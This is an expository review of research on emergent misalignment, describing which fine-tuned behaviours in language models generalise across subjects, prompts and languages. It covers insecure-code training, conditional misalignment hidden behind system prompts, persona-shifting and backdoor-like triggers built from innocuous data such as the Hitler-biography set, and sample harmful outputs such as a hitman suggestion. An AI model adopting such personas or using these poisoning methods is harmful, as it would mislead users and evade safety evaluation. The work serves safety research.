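# Predicting Which Fine-Tuned Behaviors Generalize and Which Stay Local

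## What it means for a learned behavior to spread or stay local

Fine-tuning trains an already trained language model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Companies and researchers use it to give a general-purpose model a particular skill or manner, such as answering a bank's customers or reasoning more briefly. The dataset covers only a small fraction of the inputs the model will later receive. On other inputs, the model may show the new behavior or act as it did before. The *breadth* of a learned behavior is how far it appears beyond the fine-tuning inputs, and its opposite is *narrowness*.

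Whether a developer wants a behavior to spread depends on the case. A developer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests in English presumably wants it to refuse them in Swahili too, but one who trains a model to be playful in one product may not want jokes in its medical answers. Spread is a more serious concern when the training data are harmful, because fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data can produce broadly harmful behavior, which is called emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that was fine-tuned to write insecure code. It then gave harmful answers to 20% of a set of selected questions, while the original model gave none.

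### Fine-tuning, LoRA and system prompts

A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers arranged in matrices. In supervised fine-tuning, each training example pairs a prompt with a desired reply. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that reply, so an unlikely reply gives a high loss. The training program shifts the weights slightly in a direction that lowers the loss, then moves on to the next batch of examples.

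Much of the research on breadth uses a cheaper method called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It freezes each original weight matrix *W* and adds a small correction:

W′ = W + γBA

Here *B* is a tall, thin matrix, *A* is a short, wide one, and γ is a constant. Training changes only *A* and *B*. The rank of the correction is the number of columns in *B*. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 32 adjusts about 262,000. The original paper, *LoRA* (2021), reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters for GPT-3.

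Thinking Machines, an AI company, found in *LoRA Without Regret* that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. But Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structures. A result about how broadly a behavior spreads under LoRA may therefore not hold for full fine-tuning.

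Chat models also take a *system prompt*, text that comes before the user's message and usually sets a role or some rules. "You are a helpful assistant" is a common one. A system prompt can produce a *persona*, a consistent pattern of behavior that a short character description can capture. The *default persona* is the one a chat model shows without a system prompt.

### Many rules fit the same examples

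Suppose a dataset holds several thousand questions about health, each with a confident and harmful reply. The rule "give bad medical advice" fits every example, and so do "give bad advice" and "be harmful". A rule based on the prompt's form would also fit, such as "give bad advice when the prompt is a short question in English".

A model following any of these rules could reach the same low training loss, and it would score the same on new health questions from the same source. The rules predict different behavior only on other inputs. If asked about mortgages, a model following the medical rule would answer well, but one following "give bad advice" would answer badly. A request for a poem isn't a request for advice, so only "be harmful" predicts a harmful response. The medical rule still applies to a health question in French, but the rule about short English questions doesn't.

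Machine-learning researchers call this situation underspecification. In the definition of *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), a training procedure is underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar expected error on data of the training kind. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) moves the definition closer to the question of breadth, by counting the ways to fit the data that lead to different predictions *out-of-domain*, that is, on inputs of a kind absent from training. (*In-domain* inputs are of the kind used in training.)

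Whether a learned behavior spreads or stays local depends not only on the training data but also on inductive bias, which is whatever leads a learner to favor some solutions over others. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) points out that a pretrained network can have entirely different inductive biases from one trained from scratch. This matters a good deal for fine-tuning, which always starts from a model already trained on a large amount of text. The research agenda *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization* raises the open question of which policy a model tends to learn by default when several achieve similar loss.

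An experiment can at least show, after training, which of two features a model has learned to use. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) tested this with RoBERTa, an earlier language model, on 20 deliberately ambiguous classification tasks. Each task paired one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features, such as "the main verb ends in -ing" with "the sentence contains the word *the*". The two features always occurred together in the training data, so the model could use either one to classify the sentences. In the test sentences, which came from a different domain, the features were separated, so the model's labels showed which one it was using. Nine control tasks, one for each feature, checked that the model could learn the feature from unambiguous data. Without these controls, a preference for the word *the* might only mean that the model had no usable representation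 of verb forms.

The same contrast applies to fine-tuned behavior in chat models. A *surface feature* is a property of the text's form, such as its language, layout, length or use of a fixed phrase. An *abstract concept*, such as harmfulness or flattery, is a property of meaning that the model represents across many surface forms. A behavior tied to an abstract concept should generalize further than one tied to a surface feature, but how much further depends on the concept. For example, "medicine" is also an abstract concept, but a behavior tied to it would stay within medical topics.

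Saying that a fine-tuned model learns a "rule" is a simplification. The network contains no sentence such as "give bad advice", and its behavior seldom matches a single rule exactly. The insecure-code model of Betley and colleagues wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on coding tasks and gave harmful answers 20% of the time elsewhere, so neither "write insecure code" nor "be harmful" describes it well. A behavior can spread partially, which often means that it appears in other contexts only some of the time.

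### Activations, directions and cosine similarity

Several attempts to predict breadth use the model's internal computations. As the model processes text, each layer computes a vector for each token, typically a list of several thousand numbers. This vector is the token's *activation* at that layer.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) reviews a good deal of evidence suggesting that many properties of text correspond to *directions* in the space of activations. The best-known example comes from older word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", so the same step leads from the male word to the female one in both pairs. Researchers can look for a harmfulness direction in a similar way, by subtracting the average activations over many harmless replies from the average over many harmful ones. Personas may also have directions,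 and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the default persona of chat models to one.

To compare two directions *u* and *v*, researchers mostly use cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the vectors and measures only the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is +1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. (Cosine distance is 1 minus this value.) In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several copies of the open model Olmo on different harmful datasets and extracted a direction for misalignment from each copy. The directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice had an average similarity of +0.77 across the layers, while those from bad medical advice and insecure code had an average of −0.04.

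In a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions picked at random are almost always close to perpendicular, so a value near zero is expected for unrelated properties and is weak evidence of any special separation. A value of +0.77 is much less likely to occur by chance. Not every property has a direction, however. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle.

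Researchers can also easily look for the wrong concept. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a model trained on records of the board game Othello, in which researchers used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property off the activations. Probes for black and white discs were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for "my disc" and "your disc" were right 99% of the time. The activations contained the information, but the researchers had first looked for it under the wrong description. Someone who asks whether a behavior is tied to "harmfulness" runs a similar risk, because the model's categories may not match the English word.

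### The axes of transfer

A behavior can spread or stay local along more than one axis. Experiments most often vary the subject of the conversation, its language, the format of the prompt or reply (prose, code, multiple choice), and the system prompt. A result on one axis does not establish whether the behavior spreads along the others.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) separate two of these axes, subject and system prompt. They fine-tuned copies of a Llama model on risky financial advice, each under its own unusual system prompt, such as one that mentions a random code string. When that prompt was absent, they also applied a KL penalty, a training term that penalizes departures from a reference model's output probabilities. On questions unrelated to finance, the copies gave misaligned answers about 60–69% of the time under their own training prompt and 2–5%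 of the time under other system prompts. The misalignment therefore spread across subjects but stayed mostly within the training prompt, so a tester who tried only ordinary prompts would have seen very little of it. Misalignment that appears only when the prompt resembles the harmful training data is usually called *conditional misalignment*.

### Measuring narrowness

The *in-domain rate* is the share of replies that show the behavior on inputs of the training kind. The *out-of-domain rate* is the same share on some other kind of input. Zhao and colleagues, whose study concerns system prompts, supply a simple measure that works for the other axes as well:

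narrowness = in-domain rate − average of the out-of-domain rates

Suppose a model shows a behavior in 90% of replies under its training prompt, and in 50%, 30% and 10% under three other prompts. The average for the other prompts is 30%, so the narrowness is 60 percentage points. A narrowness near zero means the prompt makes little difference.

The average hides differences between prompts. Rates of 90%, 0% and 0% under the three other prompts would also give 60 points, even though the behavior has leaked completely into one setting and nowhere else. The choice of test inputs matters too, because almost any behavior will look broad if the inputs closely resemble the training data. Zhao and colleagues sensibly leave out prompts that explicitly request the behavior, since following such a request is little evidence of transfer.

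A more basic problem arises when the model has barely learned the behavior. Suppose the in-domain rate is 8% and the average elsewhere is 5%. The behavior looks narrow if we consider only the out-of-domain rate, but very broad if we consider the 3-point difference. Both readings are wrong because there is hardly any behavior to transfer. Zhao and colleagues therefore interpret a small difference as breadth only when the behavior is strong both under the training prompt and elsewhere. In practice, researchers need to check the in-domain rate first, because if it is low, the experiment provides little evidence about breadth either way.

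Behavior that was there before training causes a different problem. In the worked example, if the original model already showed the behavior 25% of the time under the other prompts, then fine-tuning added only 5 points there, and most of the apparent spread is old. Subtracting the earlier rate helps but isn't enough, because a setting that starts high has little room to rise. The remedy is to divide the rise by the room left:

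share of room filled = (rate after − rate before) / (100% − rate before)

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to accept harmful requests with no system prompt. They then tested it with prompts that ordered it to refuse or accept such requests.

| System prompt in the test | Accepts before | Accepts after | Rise | Share of room filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
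| None (as in training) | 0% | 100% | 100 points | 100% |
| Orders refusal of harmful requests | 0% | 26.2% | 26.2 points | 26% |
| Orders acceptance | 76.1% | 100% | 23.9 points | 100% |

The behavior's rate rose by nearly the same number of points under both orders, but this was all of the possible increase under the order to accept and only about a quarter of it under the order to refuse. The correction is less reliable when the earlier rate is very near the ceiling. At 98%, a random change of one point counts as half of the possible increase, so such settings are better left out.

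All of these rates depend on deciding whether each reply shows the behavior. This is trivial when the behavior is using a fixed word. For misalignment, researchers usually use a second language model, called the judge, to score each reply from 0 to 100. Betley and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge, and used a similar judge to filter out incoherent replies. When Li and colleagues scored 200 replies by hand, their scores had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with their judge's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They take this as a sign that the judge is reliable. It is probably reliable enough for averages over hundreds of replies, if its errors are random.

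Replies that a judge marks as misaligned may not be misaligned. A judge can react to the style of a reply instead of its substance, and style is one of the things that fine-tuning changes most readily. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes versions of Qwen3-4B trained on harmless datasets, including one of fantasy stories and one of database queries. The standard judge marked many of their replies as misaligned, but some of these had only drifted into fiction or answered a personal question in the database language SQL. The format and manner of the training data had spread, which is not evidence of harmful intent. The experimenters then gave the judge a description of the training data and told it to count only a general shift toward a misaligned persona, and the rates fell. This fix may exclude too much, since the judge also discounted poor medical advice from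 a model trained on finance, which some would say is a harm that should count.

Style in the training data can also mislead, even when the judge makes no mistakes. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice didn't seem to bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second round could misalign the model again.

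## Transfer across subject domains

Researchers test transfer across subjects by fine-tuning a model on one topic and then asking it about others. Their training topics have included computer code, bird names, livestock breeding, economics and medical advice. In some experiments the new behavior appeared on nearly every subject, while in others it spread to only one related subject.

### Insecure code and its controls

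The insecure-code dataset of Betley and colleagues contains 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each, a user asks for help with a program, and the assistant replies with code that has a security vulnerability, without any comment or explanation. The requests never mention security.

After this training, GPT-4o gave harmful answers 20% of the time to eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, for example, it suggested hiring a hitman.

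Three control datasets help show which part of the data mattered. The first paired the same requests with secure code and produced no similar misalignment, so practice at coding is not the cause. A model trained on the second, which taught compliance with harmful requests, complied with them but didn't give harmful answers to harmless questions. The insecure-code model was roughly the reverse, since it usually still refused explicitly harmful requests. The third dataset kept the insecure code but changed the request so that the user asked for vulnerable code, for instance to use in teaching. This didn't produce broad misalignment either.

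This last control is the most informative. Both versions of the data teach the model to write insecure code, so a model that learned only to do that would behave the same after training on either. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent explains the difference. Giving someone flawed code is a way of harming them if they want working code, but not if they are a teacher who asked for it.

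They also tested copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B every ten training steps to see whether the broad misalignment arrives at a separate stage of training, in which case a developer could stop before it. The models' coding began to differ from that of the secure-code controls before step 40, and their alignment began to differ at around step 40. The coding behavior and the misalignment both kept strengthening after that, so stopping early would not yield a model that has fully learned the task without becoming misaligned.

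How far the behavior spreads also depends on the model. Betley and colleagues found almost no misalignment in weaker OpenAI models and about 50% in GPT-4.1, which suggested that more capable models are more susceptible. Later results don't fit this trend. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen datasets. They tested the resulting models on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and left out items on the subject of the training data. Their score is the increase in bad behavior as a share of the largest possible increase, averaged over the kinds of behavior.

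Average scores across the datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. The two newest models had the lowest scores, but this is weak evidence that newer models resist such training, because each model had only one training run per dataset. Qwen3.8-27B may also have scored low because 48 of its 64 layers use an unusual architecture, and LoRA did not change the part of those layers that passes information between tokens.

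Fine-tuning on insecure code generalized surprisingly little in this benchmark. Averaged over the eight models, the misalignment rate on the original eight questions was 0.00. But discrimination rose by 0.18 of the maximum possible increase, which those questions did not detect. A score of zero on a short list of questions is therefore weak evidence that a behavior has stayed local.

### Bird names and biographical facts

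Harmless training data can also change a model's behavior on unrelated subjects. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which the user asked for a bird species and the assistant gave a name used in the 19th century but not today. The model then acted as if it were in that century. It said there were 38 US states and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

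Other small datasets had similar effects. When the researchers trained the model to use the old German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia, it behaved as if it were in the Germany of the 1920s to 1940s. When they trained it to name only Israeli dishes, it gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. They also examined this second model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks them down into more interpretable features. Features related to Israel in general had become more active, but features for Israeli food had not.

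For another dataset, the researchers wrote 90 question-and-answer pairs containing facts that match Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. Each fact is harmless, and none identifies Hitler by itself. After fine-tuning, the model adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned. Someone screening the examples one at a time would have had little reason to remove any.

A learned concept can produce the opposite of the trained behavior. Researchers trained a model on the Terminator's benevolent goals in the later films. In the first film, set in 1984, the same actor plays a killer. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the model sometimes adopted malevolent goals, although no training example had mentioned that year or shown such goals.

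Betley, Cocola and colleagues explain the bird-name result in Bayesian terms. Compare a broad hypothesis, on which the assistant always speaks from the 19th century, with a narrow one, on which it does so only when someone asks about birds. Bayes' rule gives their relative odds after training:

P(broad | data) / P(narrow | data) = [P(data | broad) / P(data | narrow)] × [P(broad) / P(narrow)]

Every training prompt asks about birds, so the two hypotheses fit the data equally well and the first ratio on the right is 1. The result then depends on the second ratio, which compares how plausible the hypotheses were under the model before fine-tuning. Its pretraining text contains many 19th-century speakers, but presumably none who speak that way only when birds are mentioned. This explanation is reasonable, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result, and they offer no general way to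 predict which broad hypothesis a new dataset will favor.

### Behaviors that reach only related subjects

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, describe a much more limited kind of transfer. They built three training sets of about 1,000 examples each, in which every reply was appropriate to its setting. One set recommended selecting animals by sex, which is ordinary practice in livestock breeding. Another encouraged people to keep and share research data or open-source code. The third gave factual descriptions of dangerous acts, such as animals jumping from high cliffs. For each set, they prepared 1,000 similarly structured questions on a subject where the same behavior would be wrong. The subjects were, respectively, equality between men and women, app users' private data, and people's physical safety.

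They fine-tuned four small open models. The rates of misaligned answers for one of them, Qwen3-8B, were as follows:

| Test questions | Before training | After animal breeding | After data sharing | After dangerous acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 1.6% | 29.2% | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| User privacy | 0.2% | 3.6% | 15.3% | 3.1% |
| Physical safety | 6.3% | 4.4% | 6.7% | 17.0% |
| The eight standard questions | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 2.0% |

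Each dataset raised misalignment mainly on its matching questions. The largest exception was in Llama-3.2-3B, where training on descriptions of dangerous acts raised the privacy rate from 2.4% to 13.0%, well below the 31.2% after training on data sharing. So the preference for one sex carried over from livestock to people, but the model did not become generally harmful. Testing with the eight standard questions would have missed the problem almost entirely.

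The matching questions resembled the training examples in wording, so shared words might explain the transfer. To test this, Bakman and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the privacy questions with as few of the original words as possible. Misalignment fell but stayed well above its original level. In another version, they banned the 20 input words that most strongly triggered the trained replies, with similar results. Surface wording therefore explains only part of the transfer.

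Even before fine-tuning, the models' activations for the matching questions were nearly as close to those for the training questions as the training questions' activations were to each other. Fine-tuning then shifted both groups in similar directions. Subtracting the average activation of the test questions during training made the two groups less alike, and misalignment fell in most settings. But the subtraction also weakened learning. Average loss on the training replies fell from 3.99 to 1.32, rather than to 0.94 as in normal training, so some of the drop in misalignment may have occurred because the models learned less.

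The same thing can happen with data that nobody designed for the purpose. From Dolly, a public instruction dataset, Bakman and colleagues selected 391 examples in which the assistant compares several options and chooses one. A typical question is which vehicles to avoid if you don't want a flat tire. Training on these examples increased unfair choices between groups of people, such as older or disabled job applicants, more than training on 391 random Dolly examples did. In the privacy experiment, mixing about 50 good answers about user privacy into the training data removed the effect, while thousands of general safety examples did not.

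Political opinions spread further than this. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, models trained on liberal or conservative conversations shifted more on questions closer in meaning to the training data. Their results also changed on a separate task that measures gender bias. Beliefs learned as facts, from synthetic documents about subjects such as factory farming, spread less. They changed the sentiment of answers to directly related questions, but not answers to loosely related questions or behavior on other tasks.

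Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, found wider effects. They wrote right-leaning and left-leaning answers to 200 economics questions, all in dry academic prose that passed OpenAI's moderation. Training on the right-leaning answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, and training on the left-leaning answers moved it to the left. The shift was largest on ideological subjects but reached everyday matters such as planning a vacation. Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed. These results are consistent with transfer weakening over distance, although the effect extended far beyond economics. The effect was weaker when the same training answers were written in the tone of an ordinary assistant.

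The model trained on right-leaning economics produced unprompted extreme content in 28% of its answers to eight neutral questions like "What do you think about [group]?", compared with 0% for the original model. A more ordinary dataset of 50 answers about workplace policy, in the style of a human-resources consultant, moved the model left about 90% as far as the left-leaning economics did. The replication on Gemma-3 12B showed smaller shifts in the same directions.

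One of their results suggests that surface features can spread a behavior to a very distant subject as well as keep it narrow. Models trained on right-leaning economics also became more likely to turn right at a fork in the road, and those trained on left-leaning economics became more likely to turn left. Economic views have no bearing on which way to turn, so the connection is presumably the words "left" and "right".

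In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues distinguish neurons that affect a model's stance on many political topics from neurons specific to one topic. The shared neurons could explain how training on one issue shifts a model's stance on others. It is still hard to guess which associations a model will follow. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one model to prefer coastal sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones, expecting the first to become liberal and the second conservative. Both models' political answers changed substantially, but usually in similar ways and with no clear lean.

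### The probit line

These experiments mostly report one or a few rates for each model, which are hard to compare. A model that shows a behavior 80% of the time in-domain and 20% elsewhere might have learned something narrow, or it might reach 60% elsewhere after slightly stronger training. To address this, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained many versions of each model at different strengths and looked at how the two rates rise together.

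The researchers used five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Four are transformers, the usual architecture for language models (two Qwen2.5 models, Llama-3-8B and OLMo-3-7B), and Falcon Mamba-7B has a different architecture. They taught the models two personas separately. They trained the unsafe persona, which gives dangerous advice, on either medical advice or extreme sports, and tested it on the other subject as well as cooking, cybersecurity, do-it-yourself (DIY) repairs and social advice. They trained the sycophantic persona, which agrees with users' mistaken beliefs, on either legal or medical questions, and tested it on the other subject as well as finance, security and sports. This gave ten pairs of training and test subjects for unsafe advice and eight for sycophancy.

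For most pairs, the two rates approximately followed a straight line after a probit transform:

probit(out-of-domain rate) = a + b × probit(in-domain rate)

The probit of a percentage is the point on the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) that has that percentage of the area to its left. Half the area lies to the left of 0, so probit(50%) = 0. About 84% lies to the left of 1, so probit(84%) is about 1, and by symmetry probit(16%) is about −1. The transform is useful because a straight line through raw percentages would eventually go below 0% or above 100%, which is impossible for a rate. The probit scale avoids this because it runs from minus infinity at 0% to plus infinity at 100%.

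Suppose that a = −0.5 and the in-domain rate is 84%. With a slope b of 0.63, the right-hand side is −0.5 + 0.63 × 0.99, or about 0.13. About 55% of the bell curve lies to the left of 0.13, so the predicted out-of-domain rate is 55%. With a slope of 0.37, the sum is about −0.13 and the prediction is 45%. (The two slopes are real results for transfer from medical to DIY advice, but the value of *a* is only an illustration.) The same calculation for other in-domain rates gives:

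| In-domain rate | Out-of-domain rate, b = 0.63 | Out-of-domain rate, b = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 13% | 19% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 84% | 55% | 45% |
| 98% | 79% | 60% |

At an in-domain rate of 50%, the slope has no effect because the probit is zero and only *a* matters. A shallower slope gives less transfer above 50%, with a gap that widens as the behavior becomes stronger, and slightly more transfer below 50%. A shallow slope therefore mainly helps a developer who wants to teach a behavior thoroughly.

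The idea comes from research on image recognition. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared the accuracy of image classifiers on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of images. On one pair of datasets, the results for 1,060 classifiers fell almost exactly on a straight line when plotted on a probit scale, with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit. Changing the size of the model, the length of training or the amount of data moved a classifier along the line but not off it. The pattern did not hold for tumor detection. Among classifiers with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals, accuracy on images from a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%.

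A simple model explains how such a line can arise. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), each classifier has a level of skill and each image a level of difficulty, and a probit line follows if the difficulties have a normal distribution. The same reasoning can apply to a fine-tuned behavior. Suppose that training gives the behavior a strength *s*, and that each prompt has a threshold that *s* must exceed for the behavior to appear. If the thresholds for a subject have a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *d*, then:

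probit(rate) = (s − m) / d

Writing this equation for both subjects and eliminating *s* gives a straight line with these constants:

b = d(in) / d(out)

a = (m(in) − m(out)) / d(out)

A negative *a* means the behavior is harder to trigger on the new subject, and a slope below 1 means the new subject's prompts vary more in how easily they trigger it.

This derivation assumes that a single strength governs both subjects, as it would if the model had learned one abstract behavior. A straight line doesn't prove this, because two separate habits that grow at related speeds could also produce one. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that when the data contain spurious correlations, which are features that predict the right label in some of the data but not in general, the relation stays curved even after the probit transform. A behavior that depends on a surface feature of its training data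 might produce a similar curve, so a curve might be more informative than a straight line.

### How well the line predicts

The lines fit well in the experiments of Mukherjee and colleagues. With all five models pooled, R² was at least 0.9 for each of the 14 subject pairs in their main results, and it was 0.97 for transfer from medical to DIY advice. The researchers had varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻². A model hardly changes at the low end of this range and can change completely at the high end, so both rates rise a great deal. This makes a high R² easier to obtain.

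A harder test is to predict the rates of a new model. For each pair of subjects, the researchers fitted the line on four models and used it to predict the fifth model's out-of-domain rates from its in-domain rates. Here, an R² of 0 means the predictions are no better than always guessing the fifth model's average, and a negative R² means they are worse. The median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. When the researchers held out whole model families, so that neither Qwen model was used to predict the other, the medians were slightly lower, at 0.65 and 0.92.

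Sycophancy looks much more predictable than unsafe advice by R², but the typical errors were about 10 percentage points for both personas. The lower R² for unsafe advice may partly reflect a narrower range of rates, since R² depends on how much the rates vary. Predictions with errors of this size can distinguish a behavior that will spread widely from one that will hardly spread, but they cannot rule out a rare, dangerous behavior.

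Some models did not fit the shared line. For transfer from extreme sports to medical advice, OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16, while the other four models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. Seven of the 50 held-out tests for unsafe advice had a negative R². The researchers highlight OLMo's transfer from sports to cooking, which had an R² of −6.81. The model's cooking rates varied little, so even moderately inaccurate predictions were much worse than guessing the average.

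The choice of judge affected the unsafe-response rates far more than it affected the probit line. On the same 547,156 responses about medicine and DIY, the researchers' own judging procedure marked 25.4% as unsafe, and the one from Betley and colleagues 4.3%. The probit relationship held under both. An out-of-domain rate from one study therefore can't be placed on another study's line unless both used the same judge.

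The line also can't predict anything until someone has trained several models on the dataset in question and tested them on the other subject. After that, it can forecast how the next model or training run will do on the same pair of subjects. It can't forecast the effect of a new dataset, or predict that training on bird names will change a model's answers about the telegraph.

### Training choices and layer depth

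Restricting how much the weights can change, which might be expected to keep a behavior local, made little difference to the slope. LoRA limits the rank of the change, and weight decay pulls weights toward zero during training. In Qwen2.5-14B after medical training, slopes under LoRA at ranks from 1 to 256 differed from those under full fine-tuning by at most 0.13 across the five test subjects. The largest difference between weight-decay settings was also 0.13. The LoRA comparison is some evidence that results about breadth under LoRA carry over to full fine-tuning, even though the two methods leave different structures in the weights.

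Changing the dataset size, the number of passes through the data or the learning rate also mostly strengthened or weakened the behavior in-domain and in other domains together. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* When they varied the learning schedule, no strong run had better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss.

Limiting which layers were trained was more effective. Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three consecutive layers at a time and froze the rest. For transfer from medical to DIY advice, the slope was 0.63 with the first three layers trained and 0.37 with the last three. Training the last three gave the lower slope in all ten pairs of subjects for unsafe advice, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within single models. In Qwen2.5-14B, it lowered the slope by a median of 0.28 compared with training the whole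 model, more than twice the largest effect of LoRA or weight decay.

Training only the first layers can spread a behavior more readily than training the whole model. For transfer from medical advice to extreme sports in OLMo-3-7B, the slope was 1.15 when training the first three layers, 0.82 when training all layers and 0.69 when training the last three. But for medical advice and cybersecurity in Qwen2.5-7B, training the first three layers and training the whole model both gave slopes of about 0.77.

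A lower slope doesn't guarantee less transfer, since *a* can change too. The researchers matched 302 pairs of runs whose in-domain rates differed by at most two percentage points. One run in each pair trained the first layers and the other trained the last. Training the last layers gave a lower out-of-domain rate in 63% of all 1,450 comparisons, but the median difference was only about 2 points. Many of these models had barely learned the unsafe behavior, however. In the 376 comparisons where both in-domain rates were at least 50%, training the last layers gave less transfer 94% of the time, with a median difference of 28 points.

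This is strong evidence that the choice of which layers to train matters for unsafe advice, though about three-quarters of the matched pairs came from Qwen2.5-14B. It also shows that the model with one strength and fixed thresholds is too simple. The prompts were the same whichever layers the researchers trained, so the prompts' thresholds should not have changed. Training the last layers must therefore produce a somewhat different behavior, even when it appears equally often in-domain. The effect may not be specific to personas, since the slopes also fell with depth when the researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B to answer reading-comprehension questions.

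One possible explanation is that a behavior spreads through general features in some layers. The researchers looked for evidence of this using activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations as it writes, without changing its weights. They computed the average difference between activations on unsafe and safe answers at each layer of a Qwen2.5-14B model trained on bad medical advice. They then added this vector to the original model, one layer at a time, at various strengths.

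Steering produced the most unsafe answers at the middle layers and few at the early or late ones. The slopes were noisy and showed no consistent trend with depth. So the layers where a vector most easily triggers unsafe advice are not the layers where training spreads it most readily. The steering results neither support nor rule out an explanation based on general features, and the cause of the depth effect remains unknown.

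### Why sycophancy transferred almost one for one

Sycophancy, by contrast, was about as common out of domain as in domain, which corresponds to a = 0 and b = 1. A model that agreed with 60% of mistaken beliefs about law would agree with roughly 60% of those about finance. Training the first or the last layers made little difference. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sycophancy generalizes more easily than unsafe advice, so the models behave on every test subject as if it were part of the training data.

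This may be because sycophancy depends little on the subject. A model can agree with a user about insulin or contracts without knowing much about either, whereas dangerous advice about wiring differs in content from dangerous advice about medicine. If so, the models learned the abstract concept of agreeing with the user, which applies equally to all the subjects tested.

Similar prompt wording could also explain the sycophancy result. In the published training examples, a user gives a name and then says "I believe that", followed by a mistaken claim. The test prompts on finance, security and sports come from the same source as the training data, so they probably follow the same pattern. A model that had learned to agree whenever a prompt contains "I believe that" would also score the same on every subject. The prompts for unsafe advice have no fixed phrase, and most of their test sets came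 from a different source than the training data. The two personas may therefore differ in slope partly because the sycophancy prompts were more alike.

Some evidence suggests that sycophancy training can teach more than a response to a phrase. In the benchmark of Domingues and colleagues, training on one dataset of sycophantic replies raised other kinds of bad behavior by an average of 33% of the maximum possible increase. But that experiment did not vary how users express their beliefs. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by testing the same models on users who make the same mistakes without the phrase "I believe that", and on users who state correct beliefs with it.

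## Transfer across languages

Translating a prompt changes nearly all of its surface features, including the words and often the script, but keeps most of its meaning. A behavior should therefore transfer to other languages if it is tied to an abstract concept, but not if it is tied to English wording. In experiments, some behaviors taught only in English appear in many other languages, but a model that has learned a fact in English often can't state it in another language, even one it handles fairly well.

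### Conduct taught in English

Safety training in English has a reputation for carrying over poorly to other languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) notes that a model may refuse a request in English but give a harmful answer when the request is translated, especially into low-resource languages, which make up very little of models' training text.

Safety training against toxic output transferred much better across languages. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained six models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters not to continue toxic text in a toxic way. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of continuations of the same text and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. All 24,576 pairs were in English. They then tested the models in 17 languages, using prompts that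 tend to provoke toxic text. For each prompt, they sampled 25 continuations and checked whether an automatic classifier marked at least one as toxic.

In mGPT, the smallest model, this happened for 46.8% of prompts before training and 3.9% afterwards, averaged over the 17 languages. In Llama 3, the rate fell from 64.2% to 20.1%. The researchers think the larger models improved less because they were trained with a version of LoRA, which changed under 2% of the parameters.

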